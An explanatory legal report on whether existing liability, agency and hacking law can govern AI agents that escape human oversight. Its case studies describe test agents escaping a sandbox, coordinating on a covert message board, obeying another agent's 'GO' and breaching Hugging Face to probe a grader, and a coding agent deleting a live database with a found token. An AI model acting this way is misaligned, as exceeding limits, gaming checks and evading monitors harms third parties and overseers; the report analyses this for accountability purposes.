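# Whether existing law can govern AI systems that exceed human oversight

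## The assumption of human control and how it can fail

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. When it causes harm, courts and regulators look for the people or companies behind it, usually the developer (the organisation that trained or built the system) or the deployer (the organisation that used it in its own work). This works well enough when developers and deployers know roughly what the system will do. It works less well for AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions themselves, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent may act unobserved, too fast for people to follow, or in ways its operators cannot understand afterwards. How far existing law can govern such systems depends on how much of that law relies on human oversight, meaning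 people's ability to follow what a system does, understand it and correct or stop it.

Lawmakers deal with dangerous activity through liability and regulation. Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a tank at a chlorine storage plant leaks and injures the neighbours, they can sue the operator for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives every other operator a reason to look after its tanks. Under regulation, legislators set rules in advance for storing chlorine, send inspectors, and fine operators who break the rules even if nothing has leaked. The people and firms who owe duties under these rules are called regulated entities.

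Damages awards and safety rules both assume that someone at the plant can read the gauge and turn the valve. A damages award makes the next operator more careful only if more care would have made a difference, and a rule about tank pressure is useless where nobody can measure or change the pressure. Liability rules that make an operator pay without proof of carelessness depend less on what the operator knew, but a court still has to identify an operator.

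### Three assumptions in current regulation

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, part of a project funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to this assumption under the rules for online platforms, personal data and UK financial services, and under the EU's AI Act. They write that regulators try to steer how regulated entities carry out an activity, and punish those that fail to avoid the relevant harms. When an agent behaves unpredictably, it is hard to write instructions for running it, and hard to justify penalizing a firm for something it neither expected nor could have stopped. They borrow a test from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only where the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time.

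From the four regimes Reed and colleagues extract three assumptions that AI autonomy calls into question:

1. Regulated entities can assess the risks that their own activities create and guard against them, and can do the same for technology they buy in.
2. Human beings make the decisions and carry them out.
3. Regulated entities can give reasons for their decisions and explain what caused a failure, which is what allows a regulator to oversee them.

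When an organisation buys in technology, nobody in the supply chain fully understands the risks. Suppose a bank uses an agent that a software firm has adapted from a large developer's model. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may never have heard of those failures. Commercial secrecy stops them from sharing what they know, and some risks arise only when the parts of the system are combined. Yet most regulators would hold the bank responsible.

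Much legal drafting assumes that humans make the decisions. A legislator can demand "reasonable care" without defining it because people recognise competence in other people. A judge faced with a careless surveyor can ask what he or she would have done in the surveyor's place. Reed and colleagues point out that judges cannot do this with an AI system's decision, and suggest asking, for now, whether the system did at least as well as a human would have.

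When asked to explain its conduct, a language model will produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation need not reflect what caused the conduct. A firm that passes it on to a regulator may be giving a false account without knowing it.

Reed and colleagues still think regulation's basic tools are the right ones, provided that regulators bring suppliers under their authority and monitor systems while they run. They base their argument on a reading of rules and enforcement decisions, and on reasoning about how agents will affect them. They do not measure how often firms fail to foresee what their agents do, so the paper is better evidence of where the law is vulnerable than of how serious the problem is.

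### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, terms that policy documents often use interchangeably. Control means acting on the system directly, before or during operation, by setting the limits within which it may run, blocking an action, or shutting it down. Oversight is either policy and governance or work done after the event, such as reviewing logs, reporting accidents, or hearing appeals against automated decisions. They also class liability for harm as a remedial form of oversight.

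If they are right, a lawsuit acts only on people, who then have to control the machine. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that any oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control, since an alarm is of little use to someone who cannot intervene. They call the combination of oversight and control "supervision". Human oversight as defined at the start of this report covers both, because following and understanding a system are mostly oversight in their sense, and stopping it is control.

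Some systems can be controlled without a human watching them. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise in real time, but engineers can set strict limits in advance because they know the system and the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood argue that when designers cannot list those situations beforehand, somebody has to exercise judgement while the system runs. This is the case for general-purpose agents, but human oversight of them can become a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a human approves each decision without any real opportunity to disagree. The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems, so it matters a great deal whether the overseer can influence their decisions.

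They also distinguish two reasons why review after the event can miss failures, and the difference matters a great deal for the law. Reviewers may be fallible, or they may lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure at all. More review helps only when the cause is fallibility.

### Four ways oversight fails

A court or regulator that learns oversight failed also needs to know how it failed. The scale below is this report's own, and none of the works cited uses it.

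- Nobody was watching. A company lets an agent answer customer complaints over a holiday weekend, and no employee reads its replies until Tuesday.
- The system was too fast or too numerous to watch. Several thousand trading agents place more orders in a minute than a compliance team could read in a month.
- The watcher could not understand it. An engineer reads every line of an agent's change to an old payroll program and still cannot tell what the change will do.
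- The system acted against the limits set for it. An agent with instructions to stay inside a closed test network finds a gap and leaves.

The holiday weekend is an ordinary lapse. Somebody could have read the replies, and lawyers have dealt with this kind of inattention for centuries. The other cases on the scale may also involve systems that humans could have supervised. The trading firm could run fewer agents or have software watch them. The payroll engineer might have a colleague who remembers how the program works. If an agent breaks its limits in front of an attentive operator with a working off switch, the result is probably no worse than an incident report. The hard cases are those in which no available person, tool or precaution would have made supervision possible, and it takes evidence to show that a given case is one of them.

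### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own systems broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest first-hand accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It is the work of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

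OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from helping with cyberattacks. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

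A fair number of the exercises may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 make up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with each other.

The first signs of trouble came two months before the breach. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach some files it needed tried to break into an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. On 12 May another agent left a note in that service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to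 stop it. On 4 July heavy agent traffic brought the service down. The next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline and blocked the route they had found, and rebuilding the service wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By the end of 8 July the agents had internet access again and a new message board. Over the following days, METR found, roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent posted Hugging Face login credentials it had found exposed on the public internet. On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents in all took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.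 They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Fortune (2026), citing the company's reconstruction, reported 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and quoted an employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), not which model powered it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. While investigating on 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials and connected the two incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part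 on 21 July.

### What the agents were after

METR's investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before acting. They concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, and much less at stealing answers. The agents had already found a shortcut to the flags. Their chains of thought indicated that, based on ExploitGym's published description, they expected the scorer to check how they got the flags and wanted a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

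OpenAI's summary instead emphasizes the search for ready-made solutions online, which it names as a primary driver. METR's interpretation seems better supported, partly because OpenAI's summary acknowledges that in many cases agents kept working on Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag.

The two accounts agree that many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but joined anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because its instructions covered the exercise but not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part.

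METR's investigators acknowledge some large caveats to their findings. OpenAI fixed the dates they could examine and had the right to redact. Each transcript ran to many millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The broad numbers are probably sound, since they come from the message board itself and from about 1,300 transcripts, but the more detailed claims about why agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

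### Where people failed

METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The main source on that question is OpenAI itself, which has an interest in how the events are portrayed, but its admissions are still damaging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

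The team that saw the message board in May did not convey the board's significance to the leaders who handled the July outage. Those leaders fixed the one piece of software that had been broken into and let the tests restart, without understanding that agents had been communicating and reaching the internet for weeks. The on-call staff in June had seen the activity and let it continue. OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads chains of thought and flags suspicious ones, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests.

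The sandbox failed for a different reason. Agents got out through flaws in the package service that nobody had known about, which makes it harder to blame anyone for not fixing them. But OpenAI had let models trained for persistence, with their filters off, use a shared service with internet access, and agents had already got out through that service once.

### Why the case is awkward for the law

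A lawyer acting for Hugging Face would lack several of the facts that liability claims usually rely on. The breach came out of OpenAI's internal test, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype, so OpenAI had sold no product and there was no customer who had misused one. Hugging Face was a third party with no role in the test. OpenAI was one of its customers, but the attack did not arise from that relationship. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness in the specified program, and the nearest thing to an order was one agent's "GO" to another. OpenAI refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is accurate as far as the published record shows.

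People at OpenAI nonetheless designed the sandbox, switched off the filters, gave the agents enough computing budget to run for days, and restarted the tests after a serious compromise. Any claim against the company would have to be based on those decisions, because no person decided to attack Hugging Face.

The case also bears on the first assumption Reed and colleagues describe, which concerns assessing and guarding against risk. They argue that it fails because different companies in a supply chain hold the knowledge and the control. Here OpenAI held both. It built the models, ran them, hosted the package service and employed the people who noticed the message board. The knowledge still did not reach the people with the power to stop the tests. Passing more information down the supply chain, one of the remedies Reed and colleagues propose, would not have helped.

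All four failures of oversight appear in the record, though some matter more than others. The agents clearly acted against the limits set for them, and for most of the time nobody was watching, because OpenAI had not turned its monitors on. Numbers and speed made things worse, because no team of people could have read 70,000 messages as they arrived. Staff also failed to understand what they saw on the message board. That was a failure of particular people at a particular time. It does not show that the agents' conduct was beyond human understanding, since investigators were later able to reconstruct most of it, with a lot of machine help.

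OpenAI says that its monitoring software, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the agents could have been supervised in time, but nobody was supervising them. However, the claim concerns the monitors as they were in late August, after OpenAI had tuned them with hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour, and no outsider has published a check of it. METR, which has less at stake in the answer, also gave some reason to think supervision was possible. Although the question was outside its scope, it thought it likely that the ordinary filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

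## Who answers for what an AI system does

Hugging Face cannot sue the agents that broke into its servers. To recover compensation, it would have to persuade a judge that the law treats the agents' actions as OpenAI's, or at least makes OpenAI liable for them. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company.

Linking an AI system's act to a person or company is usually easier than showing that anyone knew about or intended it. Attribution is therefore difficult under rules that require knowledge or intent, because a company can build an agent, run it and profit from it without anyone there knowing what it is about to do.

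### Employers, agents and software

A company can act only through people, so courts have had to decide when it is responsible for what they do. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or fraud) that its employees commit in the course of their work. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the delivery firm even if it chose and trained the driver with care. The court has to find that the driver committed a tort, that the firm employed the driver, and that the driver was doing the job at the time rather than, for example, visiting a friend in the company van.

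Agency law covers people who act for others. For example, a restaurant's buyer can commit the restaurant to paying for a crate of fish. The restaurant is the "principal" and the buyer is its "agent", which in agency law means a person. The restaurant may still have to pay after quietly withdrawing the buyer's authority if the fishmonger had good reason to think nothing had changed.

US legislators have already extended this reasoning to contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act recognise contracts that "electronic agents" form without human review at the time. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, explain that the decision to use the system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. A firm whose purchasing software orders ten thousand chairs would therefore struggle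 to dispute the order on the grounds that nobody approved it.

Tort law is harder to apply. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, so someone must first have committed a wrong. A program cannot commit one because it owes no legal duties. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. To hold a company vicariously liable for its AI agent, a judge would have to set aside that classification and decide the case as if the agent were a person.

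Some scholars want judges to hold companies liable for their AI systems as employers are for their employees. The approach is attractive because an employer's liability depends on neither supervision nor obedience. A delivery firm pays for a crash its driver causes even though no manager was in the van. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable after one of its drivers cut across a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses. The driver was still doing the company's work, though in a way it had forbidden. The same reasoning might cover the Hugging Face attack. If METR is right that the attack was mainly a way of finding out how the scoring worked, the agents were using forbidden means to do the job OpenAI had given them.

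### Why employees are a poor model

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case against this approach. He objects first to its limited scope. Suppose a user sends an agent online to buy party supplies, and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated dealing. An employer is not liable for an employee's independent course of conduct, so a court would have to strain to hold the user or the developer liable. Or suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, without having trained it not to defame people, and on a stranger's computer it falsely calls a man an arsonist. By then the model is no longer acting for the developer in any sense that vicarious liability covers, however careless the developer was.

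Ramakrishnan also thinks that vicarious liability leads judges to examine the wrong conduct. For example, a model might tell someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because the developer connected it to a bad encyclopedia. The model may have behaved reasonably given the information it had, in which case the developer would not be vicariously liable, even though the developer chose the encyclopedia. He concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did.

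As he admits, these examples count against replacing negligence with vicarious liability, but not against having both. He replies that having both would distort developers' choices. A developer that wants to keep criminals from using its model's hacking skills could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or check users' identities before giving them access. Even if the identity checks worked better, a developer liable for the model's own "torts" would have some reason to prefer the training. This is plausible, but the effect is probably small, because a developer that skipped the better precaution could still face a negligence claim.

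The objection about baselines seems more damaging. A court decides whether a driver was careless by comparing him with a careful driver. It is much less clear what a careful model is, particularly when the model produces a diagnosis without any reasoning that a person could follow. One answer is to compare error rates, so that a diagnostic model is "negligent" if it makes more mistakes than competent doctors do. But once most competent doctors use that same model, they make the same mistakes it does, and it can never be negligent by this test. For general-purpose agents there may be no human comparison at all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI assistant that runs a whole house, a job no person has, and malfunctions so that the house burns down. Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether a system did at least as well as a human, which has the same problem.

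No such baseline is necessary when an agent does something that would be deliberate wrongdoing in a human, such as hiring a hitman. Ramakrishnan sees little conceptual difficulty in such cases, and he concedes that vicarious liability would fill a gap in the law. US courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that had relied on a careless audit recovered nothing in negligence from the accountants, because it had no special relationship with them. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online shop profitable, and the agent cheats somebody out of their savings. Under the orthodox rule, the victim would recover nothing from a developer that never tested the model for dishonesty. If the developer were liable for the agent's fraud as an employer is for an employee's, the victim could recover.

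Ramakrishnan still rejects vicarious liability, because it would not reach others who may be at fault. A testing firm may have botched its checks, a supplier may have sold bad training data, or a cloud provider may have ignored strong evidence that the model was harming people. None of them is the agent's principal in any natural sense. He would prefer courts to widen the duty of care instead. His objection is a good reason not to rely on vicarious liability alone, but a weaker reason for denying it to a fraud victim whose best option is to sue the developer.

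### When no human intended it

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), point out that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so these rules might shield the use of such systems from liability. To avoid this, they say, judges can either ascribe an intention to the agent or hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness, that does not depend on intention.

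Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a trading firm whose AI agent learned the law from a version of the US Code that predates 2010, when Congress explicitly outlawed "spoofing", the practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to move the price. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it extensively. A human trader who did this would be committing a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison. In this case, no human knowingly engaged in spoofing, and a prosecutor could at most accuse the firm's staff of failing to catch the error.

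Gervais and Nay think the problem shrinks once lawyers remember what they use intent for. Judges have never been able to look inside a defendant's head. They infer intent from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no heads to look inside. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted that he had been joking, because his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. On this view nobody has to settle whether an AI system "really" intends anything. A court has to decide whether to treat its conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule, and then attribute that conduct to the people behind it. Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

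- Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's behaviour went beyond what a human told it to do.
- Goal persistence: whether it kept pursuing an objective and adapted when it met obstacles.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its designers built it to win people's trust or affection.
- Opacity: whether anyone, its designers included, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- Deployment context: whether it operated in a high-risk field such as healthcare or finance, or dealt with children and other vulnerable people.

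They support the factors with their own experiments. They report that in fifty trials that put agents through a cascade of failures, no agent drifted from its goal. Some switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic routines by hand, without anyone suggesting it. These results make it harder to dismiss an agent's conduct as mechanically following an instruction, but they have no bearing on who should answer for that conduct.

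The Hugging Face agents would score high on autonomy and persistence, so a court using these factors might well treat the break-in as deliberate. It would still need a reason to attribute that intent to OpenAI. Judges ordinarily base a corporation's intent on the state of mind of an employee. Gervais and Nay would have them base it on a program that no employee was directing, a further step that defence lawyers will resist. Gervais and Nay also give developers, deployers, integrators and users a share of responsibility, but say little about how to divide it.

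Opacity is also an odd factor to include, because a system's behaviour can be inexplicable without having a purpose. Opacity makes more sense as a reason to relax the rules of proof. Gervais and Nay partly use it that way when they say a court could draw adverse inferences against a defendant who controlled a system but cannot say what it did.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) defines intentionality as a profile of behaviour (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence) and argues that it depends on design choices. If so, this might help a court when no human intended what an AI system did, because the court could look at the developer's dated and documented decision to build a system with that profile. But deciding to build a persistent agent is not the same as deciding to break into a particular company.

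### Hacking law after Amazon v. Perplexity

The most immediate test is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Among other things, it criminalises intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted in *AI Gone Rogue*, the day before the leading decision came out, that no court had said how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

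That decision, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, came from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an AI assistant that shops on its users' behalf. Amazon objected, and a lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to apply the Act to agentic AI. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that when a user gives the assistant a task on Amazon.com, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

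The judges based their conclusion on the statute's word "whoever". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their statement that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. They said they were not creating a general regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman observed that the ruling leads courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, with no clear line at which the provider becomes the one acting. According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case.

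This leaves open how a court should treat an agent that nobody sent. The opinion relies on the fact that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to an excerpt on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The assistant needed a shopper's request, so the judges could attribute its access to the shopper. By contrast, nobody asked the agents to break into Hugging Face. If those agents were tools, their obvious user was OpenAI, which ran them on its own systems for its own purposes. Treating them as tools would therefore give a court a defendant, but it would not establish intentional access, since as far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

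One part of the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could count as reckless. Perhaps it could, but the recklessness in that provision concerns the damage. The access must still be intentional, and carelessness about a test environment does not make it intentional.

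The precedents they cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. But Robert Morris had written the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker's software update had unintended effects on customers' vehicles, but the company had sent the update intentionally. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could show that someone at OpenAI expected agents to break into outside companies and let the tests run anyway, but the published accounts do not show this.

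Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee much the same in the autumn of 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, he testified that hacking laws are poorly equipped to reach the conduct of autonomous agents, even though that conduct is not independent of the people who made the agents. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases in which people use AI to get into computers illegally. An order can change prosecutors' priorities, but only Congress can rewrite the offence. A court is also unlikely to get the chance to rule in a case brought by Hugging Face, whose chief executive has no plans to sue, according to The Indian Express.

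### The defence that the machine acted alone

Lawmakers have been quicker to deal with a cruder argument, that a company is not responsible because its AI system acted by itself. California's Assembly Bill 316, signed on 13 October 2025 and now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars this defence in civil cases. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI, according to a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, republished by Mondaq. The Act does not create liability without fault. Defendants keep their other affirmative defences and may still offer evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that others share the blame.

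A developer can no longer tell a California jury that the agent acted on its own, but AB 316's exception for foreseeability still lets the developer argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do such a thing. For a truly unpredictable system, the two arguments are nearly the same, except that the permitted one depends on what the developer knew and tested, which plaintiffs can investigate. AB 316 therefore settles little in cases where human oversight was impossible, but it does stop defendants from ending the inquiry by blaming the AI.

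In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal heard the claim of a customer whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected that argument. This was an easy case because the airline could have checked what its chatbot told people.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US federal regulator most likely to bring such cases. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he held the post. In *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, Reuters interpreted his remarks to mean that developers who instruct agents should be liable for the harm the agents do. Ferguson also said that when AI companies had described systems as beyond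 human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had been carrying out instructions.

That is at best half right about the Hugging Face breach. The agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them, but in a way that their instructions ruled out. Ferguson's remarks are also not law. Brinsa (2026) agrees with his main point in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, but notes that no rule, statute or court holding supports the remarks. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, arguing that a provider should answer for others' misuse only if it knows or has reason to know of it. Zweifel-Keegan reports that by early October 2026 the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

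Public authorities can also use software to avoid accountability. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score claims for childcare benefit, and officials checked the riskiest ones by hand. Over the years the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money back, often in ruinous amounts. The government resigned over this in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly because the scoring had used applicants' nationality. Harsh rules and suspicious officials caused much of the harm, and the model made it worse. It was fairly easy to attribute the harm to the state, but much harder for parents to find out why the authority had picked them. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that even the officials who reviewed high-risk claims received no reasons for the score.

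### Paying and explaining

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, so it requires more of a company than attribution does. A company can pay compensation without explaining itself, as most do when they settle lawsuits.

People can't demand an explanation for an incident they don't know about. In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had got into the production systems of three outside organisations. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations had not detected the activity themselves. The breaches dated back as far as April, so for months these organisations had a possible claim against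 an identifiable company without knowing it. Ferguson tentatively suggests that the FTC might use its powers over undisclosed data breaches against AI developers, which would at least address this problem.

When several companies contribute to a system, each can describe its own part truthfully without explaining what the whole system did. Brinsa describes a company employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The company has connected the agent to its customer records and outgoing email, and the firm that built the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. If a customer's private data goes out, no single person made the decision that released it. Similarly, in 2026 one of Meta's models hacked another company during testing, and Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm running the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. According to The Indian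 Express, victims of such breaches could sue several companies over one incident, and the companies could then sue one another. These lawsuits may compensate the victim, but they give each defendant good reason to say as little as possible about its own part until the case is over.

UK financial regulators have tried to solve this by making named people responsible in advance. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, provided it proves that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator would have a strong case against a manager who let a trading agent operate without limits. But a manager who took every available precaution with a system that nobody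 understands would have taken reasonable steps, so the regulator could not penalise him or her for the breach.

Without such a rule, blame for an automated system's failures tends to fall on the human operator nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Drawing on accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979 and Air France Flight 447 in 2009, she argued that operators take the blame even when they had limited control over the machine, and that this draws attention away from the system's design.

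In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard JOLT Digest), Htin uses Elish's point to argue against laws that require a human in the loop. His example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after failing to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge. Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge". He argues that people who passively monitor a mostly reliable machine lose attention, and that the company had given her that job. He sees the same problem in child welfare work, where a social worker takes the blame for overriding a risk score if a child then dies, or for following the score if it turns out to be biased.

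The Arizona case supports Htin's argument less than he suggests. The driver was watching a screen instead of the road, and a jury could reasonably have held that against her regardless of what Uber had done. Htin also goes too far in claiming that a regulator who demands impossible vigilance makes every operator automatically negligent, since negligence requires only reasonable care. But he is right that the operator, rather than the company, tends to be prosecuted. The driver was easy to identify and her lapse was on video, while Uber's decision to rely on one bored person was spread over many meetings and employees.

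### Is there a gap at all?

Ferguson and Brinsa would say that much of this worry is misplaced, because some human always chose to switch the system on. Brinsa points out that somebody selected the model, wrote or approved its instructions, gave it credentials, and decided whether it needed permission to act. On this view, people grant autonomy to a system, and whoever granted it should answer for the results.

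Existing law can assign responsibility for an AI system's actions even when nobody was monitoring it. A company that leaves an agent to answer complaints over a holiday weekend has chosen not to read the replies, and a court should have little difficulty finding someone to hold responsible.

Existing law also copes well with systems that act quickly. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, but the law can still assign responsibility for the human choices that made it possible. As Brinsa points out, people had left a token with the power to delete live data where the agent could find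 it, and the platform required no second step. Those choices were made earlier, when people had time to think about them. Because they were made at several companies, a lawsuit would take longer.

This view is weaker when the people in charge could not understand the system. An engineer who approves an agent's change to payroll software without understanding it has chosen to take a risk. If the change leaves staff underpaid, that choice may be enough to make the employer pay for the harm, but it is not enough under a rule that applies only to people who knew what would happen. The adverse inferences that Gervais and Nay recommend would help the staff win their case, but the staff would still not learn what went wrong.

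Where the system acted against its limits, the deployer chose to run it but forbade what it did. OpenAI's position then resembles that of the bus company in *Limpus*. The choice to deploy may well be enough for liability in a civil court, but probably not under the CFAA. People who say there is no gap are right that there is nearly always somebody to sue. But legislators wrote many rules, especially criminal ones, for people who choose the act itself, and a deployer may have chosen only to run the system.

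### Making the system a legal person

Some scholars would close the remaining gap by giving AI systems legal personality. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run. Companies, too, are legal persons. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several US states already lets an AI system operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

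Legal personality would repair some of the defects described above. A legal person can owe duties and break them, so vicarious liability would have the primary wrong that it currently lacks. If the state also required each artificial person to hold money or insurance, victims could collect even where they could not trace a human owner. Legislators could achieve part of this without giving AI agents the rights of a person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes treating them as "duty-bearing legal actors", which would allow a court to find that an agent had broken the law.

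In practice, though, the money would come from the developer or deployer, whom the victim can often sue already. Gervais and Nay add that an AI system cannot feel punishment or shame, and they worry that legal personality would let the humans who control it shift the blame. In company law, an owner who puts a risky business into a company with no assets can walk away when it fails, and a developer could do the same with an agent. Legal personality would not help with accountability either, because the system's explanations of its own conduct would be no more reliable than they are now.

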